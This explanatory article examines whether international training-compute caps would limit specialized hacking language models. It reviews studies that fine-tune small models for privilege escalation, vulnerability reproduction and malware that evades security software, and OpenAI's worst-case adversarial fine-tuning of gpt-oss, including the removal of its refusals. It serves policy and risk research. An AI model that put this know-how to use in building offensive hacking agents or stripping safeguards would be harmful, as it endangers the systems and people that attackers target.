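# Specialized security models trained far below frontier compute

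## What specialized security models are and what a compute cap counts

A specialized security model is a language model trained further on security tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking into a practice network. Developers usually start with an existing general-purpose model, called the base model. Defenders want these models because they can find weaknesses before an attacker does, but attackers can use the same skill to find weaknesses to exploit.

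A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Since 2023, several groups concerned about extremely powerful AI have proposed a training-compute cap, an international rule that would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, contains a full draft treaty of this kind. A cap is attractive because very large runs need thousands of expensive specialized chips, which governments can track more easily than code or knowledge.

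A limit on training compute may not control hacking skill if a state or firm can turn an existing model into a specialized security model with little additional compute. Researchers disagree about whether the skill comes mainly from security data and places to practice, the base model's general ability, or the software and human expertise around the model. The limit's effect also depends on how training compute is counted, which differs between proposals.

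### How a model acquires security skill

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. Developers run trillions of words of text and code through the model and adjust its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The model gains security knowledge as a by-product, because the public internet holds decades of vulnerability reports, and a model that has learned to predict such text can often recognize a common type of flaw in new code.

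Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. One form, fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which for security work might be several thousand worked solutions to hacking puzzles. In another form, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in a simulated environment, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A security environment might contain a deliberately flawed program and a scorer that checks whether the model made the program crash. Reinforcement learning suits hacking better than essay writing, for example, because a computer can often check the result without a human judge.

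Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer could have a leading model solve security tasks, record its steps, and fine-tune a much smaller model on the records. The student might start as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In that case the developer pretrains neither model.

A harness is software that gives a model tools, divides up its work and checks its results, without changing the model's parameters. A security harness might assign each file of a large program to a separate copy of the model, then rerun every reported crash to discard false alarms.

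*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at 200%. They also cite estimates that post-training improvements can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. These figures cover post-training in general, so they are weak evidence about hacking in particular. The leading companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so 1% is probably too low for a model trained heavily that way.

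### Size, price and training compute

When people call a specialized model "small" or "cheap", they can mean any of three separate quantities, and a cap on training compute limits only one of them. People often conclude from these words that a compute cap would miss the model, but that depends on which quantity they mean.

Model size is the number of parameters. It determines how much memory a computer needs to run the model. Training compute depends on size but also on how much material the model trains on, and a common rule of thumb connects them:

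training compute ≈ 6 × (parameters in use) × (tokens of training text)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. By this formula, fine-tuning a model that uses 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of security examples takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the formula gives, because the model must also generate its attempts.

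Parameter count alone is a poor guide to total training compute. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The OpenAI model took more compute even though it has fewer than a fifth as many parameters. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and training runs differ widely in length.

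Price per token is the fee a provider charges for running a finished model. It reflects the model's size and the provider's hardware and profit margin. A distilled student model can be very cheap to run even if its teacher required one of the largest training runs in the world. A low price per token also doesn't make a whole job cheap, since a weaker model may need hundreds of attempts where a stronger one needs a few.

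FLOP, a total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To give a sense of the amounts in the treaty proposals, Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's later H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, they would reach 10^23 in about ten weeks.

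### The stages of an intrusion and the tests for each

Hacking is a sequence of different tasks, and a model may do well at one and badly at another. Four tasks matter most here. The attacker finds a flaw in some software, then builds a working exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something useful, such as the power to run commands on the machine. From that machine, the attacker moves through the network toward whatever is valuable, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. Throughout, the attacker tries to stay undetected. Security professionals use finer divisions (MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behavior, has more than a dozen categories), and some intrusions skip steps. For example, someone with a stolen password may not need a flaw or an exploit.

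Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks cover the early stages on a small scale. The task's creator plants a weakness in a small program or website and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. Recovering the flag solves the task. Students have trained this way for decades, and the format is well suited to automatic scoring. But CTFs are much easier than real work because the solver knows that a flaw exists and that someone has already found a solution, the program is usually short, and nobody is watching for intruders.

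Vulnerability benchmarks use real software instead. CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, contains 1,507 tasks drawn from past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model receives the code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. An attempt succeeds if the input makes the old version fail but not the repaired one. The code is as large and untidy as code in actual use, so CyberGym is a harder test of reading software than most CTFs. But the description tells the model roughly what to look for, so the main task measures the ability to reproduce known flaws more than the ability to find unknown ones. The task also doesn't require a finished exploit, and taking control of a program is often much harder than making it crash.

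Cyber ranges test whether a model can move from machine to machine. A range is a simulated network, sometimes with dozens of computers, in which the model starts at one point and must reach a target such as a protected database. Evaluators commonly count how many steps of the attack it completes. Because the steps depend on one another, a range also tests whether the model can carry out a long plan, which separate puzzles cannot test.

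Staying undetected is the stage these tests cover least. A range measures it only if the network includes monitoring software or human defenders who respond, and many ranges have neither. This also matters for training, because reinforcement learning needs a score. A program can easily check for a recovered flag or a crash, but checking whether a competent security team would have noticed an intruder requires a realistic stand-in for that team.

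### What the proposed caps would forbid

A compute cap in the strict sense forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. Laws already refer to training compute, but they use it to trigger duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed that Britain go further and require a license for training above the same figure.

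An early proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), recommended a global cap at 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Later proposals have set figures up to a thousand times higher. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would start at 10^27 FLOP, and a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues sets its prohibition at the same level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" built into chips and supply chains. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four, including the 2025 Miotti plan, named a threshold in FLOP.

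| Proposal | Forbids training above | Lighter controls | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | Developers must show evidence of safety above a lower, unspecified level | Prevent human extinction from advanced AI |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Prevent premature superintelligence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | None specified in FLOP | Prevent uncontrollably powerful AI |
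| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting above 10^25 | Prevent runaway superintelligence |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | Licensing above 10^25 | Similar to Aguirre's, by his account |

The 10^25 entry is the least firm. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, and they expect an expert panel to revise it.

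The table's limit on post-training bears most directly on specialized models. Scher and colleagues included it because a ban on new large runs leaves the old models in circulation. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall published parameters, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could stop people from modifying the models heavily. Their draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, subject to the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

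The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition excludes a harness, which does not change the parameters. On a plain reading, it also excludes the earlier training of a teacher model.

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre instead counts a base model's compute toward any model fine-tuned from it, plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. A distilled model's total also includes its teacher's compute. The limit applies to each output as well, so a harness combining several models would have to add up the training compute of all of them. Heim and Koessler, who favor thresholds as a first filter for regulators rather than a ban, would count only pretraining. They point out that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that measuring every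 version would be a heavy burden for a small change in the total. The AI Act's Recital 111, by contrast, counts all the compute that goes into improving a model before its release.

The choice of rule can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a firm takes an existing open-weight model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gives it security training worth 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would count only the new training, which falls below the monitoring level, so the firm would not need approval. If that draft used Aguirre's cumulative count, the total would be about five times its limit of 10^24 FLOP. The model would be well under Aguirre's own limit of 10^27 FLOP, and would fail only if the firm had distilled it from a teacher model above that limit.

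None of these caps has hacking as its main target. Scher and colleagues name wide-scale cyberattacks among the dangers of advanced AI, but class them as catastrophes humanity could probably survive. Their thresholds guard against superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They also expect a halt to reduce misuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the thresholds should leave out most household and personal computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues also list cyberattacks among the risks of large training runs.

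Aguirre accepts that a compute cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He suggests closer scrutiny for especially risky uses, such as an expert virology model, however much compute they involve. He also predicts that developers with a fixed compute budget would probably spend about half of it on general pretraining and the rest on very high ability in a narrower range of tasks, which he counts as a benefit of his plan. A compute cap alone would not prevent a developer from choosing hacking as the narrow task.

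## The view that security data and practice environments matter most

Some researchers treat hacking as a set of skills that a model can learn from good practice material, and they think developers run short of that material sooner than they run short of chips. The material consists of reinforcement learning environments and records of security tasks that a person or another model has solved correctly. On this view, a developer with good material needs very little training compute, so a cap on compute would barely constrain them.

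### The argument from protein folding

This view predates most of the experiments that now support it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for governing AI through the chips it runs on, but acknowledged specialized low-compute models as a weak point of their proposal. They reasoned that a model trained on high-quality data for one task needs far less compute than a general model to excel at it. Their example was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. None of the proposed bans, from Miotti and Wasil's to Aguirre's, would forbid a run of that size. They warned that if a model trained with so little compute could do serious harm, compute controls might miss it or might burden harmless activity.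 They concluded that such models need other kinds of regulation.

AlphaFold 2 is an imperfect analogy for hacking models. DeepMind trained it to solve one well-defined problem, using a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Breaking into software requires reading unfamiliar code, choosing tools and revising a plan, and no comparable public archive of successful intrusions exists. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 from scratch, so its total compute was small, whereas developers of security models nearly always build on another company's large pretraining run. For hacking, the argument therefore applies only to the extra compute needed to teach a pretrained model the skill.

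Sastry and colleagues also pointed to a 2023 US executive order that adjusted its reporting threshold to the danger. The order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. Such a rule works when the risky data looks different from other data. Security data is mostly code, bug reports and logs of typed commands, much like the data for ordinary programming, so a regulator would struggle to tell which training runs should get the lower threshold.

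### Why hacking suits learning by trial and error

The argument fits hacking better than one might expect because attempts can be scored automatically. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain that success is usually obvious, as when a locked file opens or a scrambled message becomes readable. They call this a strong verifier. It lets a developer run a model through the same task many times and keep only the successful attempts, without paying experts to write solutions. Wei and colleagues also expect attackers to pay for the compute, because a successful attack can be very profitable.

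Learning by trial also requires a way to start again. A copy of a program on the developer's own computer can be reset after every attempt, so practice requires only compute. A company's live network keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, it may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and an attacker may get only one chance. Wei and colleagues therefore expect attackers who face live systems to improve beforehand by practicing on copies.

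The automatic check has to be accurate, because its errors train the model incorrectly, and accuracy is hard to achieve for real software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training the model to reproduce known flaws. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding crashes in open-source programs, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases, but a large program can crash in dozens of ways, and the check has to recognize the particular flaw in question. The CyberGym benchmark compares the program before and after its repair, which gives wrong results when the repair was incomplete or other code changed at the same time. A language model used as the judge gives different verdicts on the same attempt.

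Practice material is also scarcer for security than for ordinary programming, according to *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which calls the availability of training data "the binding constraint". An ordinary bug makes a test fail, so software can find and label examples by the thousand. A security flaw has to pass the normal tests and appear only when someone supplies a hostile input. Most collections also depend on flaws that people have found and disclosed, so they grow only as fast as people find them. Lbath and colleagues got around this by planting new flaws in existing programs and checking each one automatically, which gave them 1,034 usable cases across 80 projects.

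Wei and colleagues tested how much an automatic check can help someone with almost no budget improve a model. They limited themselves to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost less than $36 to rent, and used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 36 CTF tasks from a competition for high-school students, the model solved 58% in a single attempt, and the best method improved on that baseline by more than 40%.

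The best method in this experiment involved no training. After each failure, the model rewrote the instructions for its next attempt and tried again. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so part of the gain came from having more tries. The experiment supports the idea that automatic checking makes small amounts of compute useful, but a cap on training would not limit this use of compute, because the model's parameters never changed.

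In a separate test of training, Wei and colleagues ran the model on 54 practice tasks from the same competition and fine-tuned it on 33 records of its own successful attempts. After five passes through those records, it did consistently better on the test tasks. After ten, its answers had become less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. Thirty-three examples is very few, but the practice and test tasks were closely related.

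### A few hundred verified examples

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that data quality matters. The researchers turned 658 old competition puzzles from a teaching archive at Arizona State University into working practice environments. Their software converted the whole set in minutes, whereas an experienced person can take an hour per puzzle. Two large open-weight models then attempted the puzzles. The researchers kept 486 records in which the model had actually captured the flag, with at most two per puzzle so that easy ones would not dominate.

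They fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on these records and tested them on 323 other puzzles from high-school, university and professional competitions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved in a single attempt, with the average weighted by the number of puzzles.

| Model | High school (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
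| Qwen3-32B after training | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, which produced some of the records | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

The smaller models improved too, from 20.1% to 25.7% with 14 billion parameters and from 13.3% to 18.9% with 8 billion. The largest model scored slightly higher on average than DeepSeek-V3, from which it had partly learned, but most of the points came from the high-school puzzles. It still failed about nine in ten of the university puzzles and remained well behind DeepSeek-V3 on the professional ones.

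Zhuo and colleagues compared these models with Cyber-Zero, an earlier project that fine-tuned the same Qwen3 models on 9,464 records. Cyber-Zero had no working environments, so a language model simulated each system's responses and nobody could confirm that the solutions worked. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 33.4%. Zhuo and colleagues got nearly the same result with 486 records, about a twentieth of the data, which they had checked by running them. Scores rose almost in a straight line as they added records, with no sign of leveling off at 486, though that is a small range to extrapolate from.

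The training data still contained human expertise. When the models were stuck, Zhuo and colleagues gave them hints from write-ups, the free explanations that competitors publish for other people after a contest, and removed the hints from the records afterwards. With hints, Qwen3-Coder, one of the two models that produced the records, solved 32.5% of the practice puzzles, up from 23.9% without them.

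### Small models with one skill

Researchers had reported strong small models before this. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to attack simulated networks and found it comparable to GPT-4, one of the leading models until that year. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), another 7-billion-parameter model, Cipher, matched a general model ten times its size in the same year, after training on 300 write-ups from a commercial practice site.

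The most careful recent study is *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), from TU Wien in Austria. It covers privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary user's account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. The team started from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, small enough for a single consumer graphics card. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 records of successful attempts by a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments that their software generated automatically. They tested the resulting model, PrivEsc-LLM, ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt.

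The untrained model succeeded in 40.8% of the 120 attempts. Fine-tuning raised that to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning to 93.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a leading closed model at the time of the tests in spring 2026, succeeded every time. When each model had only five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM did better, at 78.3% against 66.7% for Opus. Over 20 rounds, PrivEsc-LLM also beat Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model nearly eight times its size, which succeeded in 80.8% of attempts. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with no security training reached 51.7%, so a moderate increase in size helped much less than security training did.

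Normann and colleagues estimate that training the final model cost $121, including about 11.5 hours of reinforcement learning on four H100 chips. The estimate excludes their own time and the alternatives they trained and rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 83 times as much as PrivEsc-LLM for each successful attempt. The teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, succeeded in 99.2% of attempts at about twice PrivEsc-LLM's running cost. An attacker who could use DeepSeek V4 Flash directly would therefore gain mainly privacy and a modest saving from training a smaller model.

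Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* describes an attempt to train a small model for a task that is harder to learn from examples. Outflank, which sells tools for simulated attacks, wanted the model to write one kind of malware, a program that starts hidden code on a Windows computer without alerting Microsoft's business security software. To make the model, Dante-7B, it fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter programming version of Qwen2.5 for 13 hours on eight H100s, mostly on solutions to programming contests. It then ran reinforcement learning on the same chips for another 56 hours. The two stages together took about a fifth of the chip time that Scher and colleagues calculate for 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft treaty starts to require approval.

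Outflank tested Dante against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which were strong general models in 2025. Claude almost tied with Dante at writing programs that compiled, but its programs were far less likely to work or to avoid detection by security software. Dante beat DeepSeek R1 by a wide margin with about a hundredth of its parameters, but it produced a working program that raised no alert in only a little over 8% of attempts. Success was much more likely with eight attempts at a task than with one, and each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, so the low rate is less of an obstacle for someone who can discard the failures.

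Dante is the clearest case for learning without expert examples. About 12% of its fine-tuning examples were malware of the relevant kind written by DeepSeek R1, and most of those programs didn't work. Outflank left out the few that had escaped detection, so that any skill at evasion would have to come from trial and error. It also contributed no malware of its own. Outflank concludes that a person could train such a model without knowing how to evade detection themselves. That is true of the evasion, but building a reliable system for testing malware takes its own expertise, which Outflank's staff had.

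### Larger models and real software

Work in 2026 has moved from puzzles and single techniques toward flaws in real programs, and from very small models to large ones. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. The researchers, most of them at Beihang University in Beijing and the company IQuest Research, collected real flaws from public sources and had another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, try to reproduce them using a written guide to analyzing vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 on records of the successful attempts, using 256 chips, and tested it on CyberGym without the guide and with a limit of one hour per task.

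Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6% of the CyberGym tasks before this training and 58.1% after it. In the same harness and with the same time limit, GLM 5.2 solved 43.3% and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, solved 51.7%. Both are larger general models of about the same generation, and one of them had been the specialized model's teacher. A student can overtake its teacher here because the automatic check discards the teacher's failures, so the student learns only from successful attempts. The harness still made a big difference, as the trained model's score ranged from 45.6% to 58.1% depending on how the software condensed its notes when a task ran long.

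Li, W and colleagues (2026), a team of seven independent researchers, got a similar result with less hardware. In *Feyospace-v1*, they fine-tuned three open-weight models of 27 to 122 billion parameters. The best one solved 63.24% of CyberGym, which placed it tenth on the public ranking on September 1, 2026.

Lbath and colleagues used their planted flaws to fine-tune three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 for defense, then tested how often each model could repair a real flaw. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, improved from 58.0% to 72.7%, close to the 74.0% scored by its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They needed only one H200 chip, a successor to the H100. All three sizes improved, but the smallest, which had little ability to begin with, rose only from 6.0% to 9.3% with the same teacher.

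The penetration-testing survey also lists Pentest-R1, CyberRL and Pen-Strategist (2026) among models trained on security tasks. Another system, xOffense, uses a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to direct several agents that divide an attack between them. These projects show that specialized training is common and within reach of small teams. However, published results probably overrepresent successes, and after OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for hacking, the model still trailed the company's best closed model of the time.

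### One task per model

The most obvious weakness of this evidence is that each model does one thing. PrivEsc-LLM needs someone else to break in first. Dante writes one type of program, and the CyberFactory model reproduces flaws that someone has already described. An attacker using a model that excels at one stage of an intrusion must still carry out the other stages.

When developers keep retraining a single model, a new skill can erase an old one. The training method used by Normann and colleagues partly addresses this problem. It leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and produces an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that modifies how the model behaves. A developer could train a separate adapter for each security task and load whichever one is needed, without losing earlier skills. At roughly $121 each, dozens of adapters would cost less than one engineer's monthly salary.

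That price covers only the computing. Every new skill also needs its own practice environment and reliable check, and some skills, such as deciding which of a company's computers is worth attacking, have no obvious check. A system with several adapters also has to choose the right one at the right moment and pass on what the last one found, which none of these studies tested. A strong general model could do the choosing, but then the attacker would again depend on general capability, at least for planning.

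### Tests that resemble the training

Several of these models also took tests that closely resembled their training. Normann and colleagues were unusually open about this. They kept the test's passwords, file locations and program names out of the training environments so the model could not remember answers. But 10 of the 12 test scenarios involved types of weakness the model had practiced, and it solved all 10 every time. On the one type they held back from training, it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while Gemma 4 31B, without any of their training, succeeded in all 10. Their explanation is that the small base model had learned too little in pretraining about the technology involved, and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do.

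They also saw the model overfit to its training environments. Under all four scoring rules they tried, success on new environments eventually fell while success on the training environments stayed high. Stopping early solved the problem for their purposes. The decline suggests that more compute on the same environments would not have added much skill, but more varied environments might have.

The other studies have the same problem to different degrees. Outflank trained and tested Dante against the same security product, so its results are weak evidence about any other product. CyberFactory drew some of its training material from OSS-Fuzz, the source of CyberGym's tasks, so the training and test flaws would be similar even if none appeared in both sets. Lbath and colleagues warn that puzzle-solving skill transfers poorly to real software, so CTF-Dojo's scores on high-school-level puzzles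 are a weak guide to how dangerous its models are.

Lbath and colleagues also ran the best test of transfer, training their models only on C and C++ programs and then testing them on flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go. Some skill carried over, though all the scores were low. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, the 12-billion-parameter model improved from 3.9% to 12.8% on the stricter measure. The 31-billion-parameter model improved from 12.2% to 14.8%, a much smaller gain than it had made in C and C++.

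A defender of the view could reply that resemblance isn't always a flaw in the test. Normann and colleagues chose weaknesses that practitioners routinely look for on a newly compromised computer, and two professional testers judged the selection representative. If most real computers have familiar weaknesses, practicing on those weaknesses is sensible training, and an attacker with many possible targets can skip computers without them. This reply works for common mistakes on poorly maintained systems, but much less well for a well-defended target, where an attacker may need a flaw that nobody has seen before.

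### Comparisons with older models

The general models in the 2025 studies are now far behind. After its security training, the CTF-Dojo model solved 17.5% of Cybench, a set of professional puzzles. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (November 2026) reported 97.5% on the same benchmark with GLM-5.2, a general open-weight model, running in a harness built for security work. Dante may no longer beat the best general models either, since the ones it beat date from early 2025.

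Even in a new study, the choice of comparison models can make a specialized model look better than it is. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters played a simulated network defense game much better than several closed models. Its gap from the ideal result was 217, against 511 for the best closed model. But the closed models came from their companies' cheap ranges, and all of them did worse than a strategy that spread its choices evenly, which had a gap of 480. The study shows that a small model can learn a specialized game, but not how the strongest general models would do.

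Whether it matters that general models have moved ahead depends on what makes a model dangerous. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between reaching a fixed level of ability, which takes less compute every year, and staying at the frontier, which takes more. If a model at some fixed level of ability can seriously damage ordinary hospitals or water companies, a specialized model that reaches that level with little compute is dangerous even if better models exist. But if defenders use the best models to find and repair flaws first, a weaker model may find little left to exploit. The view that data matters most is much stronger in the first situation, which is likely for many targets because few organizations patch their systems quickly.

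Developers can also start specialized training again from each new open-weight model, as CyberFactory did with Qwen 3.5, so specialized models needn't stay at their 2025 level. But Xiaomi included reproducing real software flaws among the reinforcement learning tasks for its general model MiMo-V2.6, so some of a recent general model's hacking ability may come from the kind of environment this view emphasizes. That makes it hard to credit a rising score to general capability alone. It also weakens the case for a separate small model, because a developer with a large compute budget can use the same environments and start from a stronger base.

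## The view that hacking skill follows general capability

Other researchers think that a model becomes good at hacking mainly by becoming good at programming, reasoning and working independently for long periods, and that extra security training adds little. So far, the largest general training runs have produced the strongest models in all three. If this view is right, a cap on training compute would limit hacking skill along with other abilities, because a developer could not make up for a weak base model by training it on a few thousand security tasks.

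### Why intrusion draws on general skills

Much of the work in an intrusion is similar to what a programmer does when repairing a large, unfamiliar system. The intruder and the programmer both read other people's code and manuals, write small programs, work out why they failed, and keep track of what is still worth trying. On this view, a model that can do the programmer's job already has most of what it needs to carry out an intrusion.

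General reliability is especially valuable in an intrusion because it takes many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps that depend on one another, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish the whole attack only about 36% of the time. Specialized training that made five of the steps perfect would raise that to about 46%, but a general improvement that brought every step to 99% would raise it to about 82%. A mistake doesn't always end a real attack, since an intruder who notices it can often go back and try something else, but noticing mistakes and recovering from them are general skills too.

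Intrusions also vary a great deal because each company runs its own mixture of products. Many are obscure, and a developer cannot build a practice environment for every one. A model pretrained on the documentation for thousands of products has at least a starting point. Normann and colleagues ran into this problem with their 4-billion-parameter model. It usually failed on the one type of weakness they had left out of its training, while a larger general model always succeeded.

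Hacking scores have also risen quickly in models that their developers did not market as hacking tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI built the later model for long programming jobs, so the gain is consistent with the idea that coding skill carries over to hacking, but OpenAI may also have trained the model on security tasks.

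### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran the most direct test of this view in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the model through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes an adversary with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers acted as the adversary, using the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

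The researchers trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, which covered cryptography, reverse engineering, web attacks and several other skills. The challenges came from high-school and university competitions and from a set with no difficulty label. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web. To keep it from looking up answers, the researchers blocked every site they could find that carried solutions, along with any page that contained a challenge's flag. They used Cybench, a separate set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

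The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, rating four easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could complete all five.

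The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal model that preceded o3, and then on the same solutions after gpt-oss had reworded them in its own style. In another test, they had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

The model's failures are the best evidence that hacking skill follows general capability. Most had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made errors in calling its tools, ignored hints, dropped promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed the answer instead of continuing. These faults would hurt performance on many kinds of computer work, and training on more code-breaking puzzles would not obviously fix them. Web access made little difference. Even after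 training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss through a similar process for biology, and its scores rose substantially on many tests. Most of that gain came from using the browser and from removing the model's refusals to answer dangerous questions. The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The biology result is therefore weak evidence of how well this kind of training teaches a new skill, or of whether hacking is harder to teach.

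An adversary could also let the weak model try again and again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the scores they had measured:

success within k attempts (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much each new attempt resembles the earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. For example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would need 27 attempts to reach 75% if α were 1, and about 730 if α were 0.5. From the actual scores, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

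Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could make this many attempts when searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay undetected on a live network. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for limited ability much more easily in finding flaws and writing exploits than in moving through a network unnoticed.

The imagined budget of $1 million is large compared with the proposed caps. At about $4.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the highest rental price consistent with Wei and colleagues' $36 budget, it buys roughly 220,000 hours. By Scher and colleagues' figures for the same chip, that is up to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times the post-training limit in their draft treaty. The true figure would be lower because chips in real training runs work well below full speed. OpenAI did not publish how much compute its run used. Even so, the study's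 imagined adversary had more compute than the strictest proposal would allow and gained very little.

### Reasons to doubt the OpenAI result

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real adversary might do better. Their training set was small and covered the skills unevenly, with many code-breaking puzzles but no examples of real flaws unknown to the software's maker. Their harness was basic, and they cite earlier work that got better results by using software to divide a task among several copies of a model. The test scores had margins of error several points wide, so an improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and their findings contributed to its decision to do so. But they also had better training software than almost any outside adversary would have.

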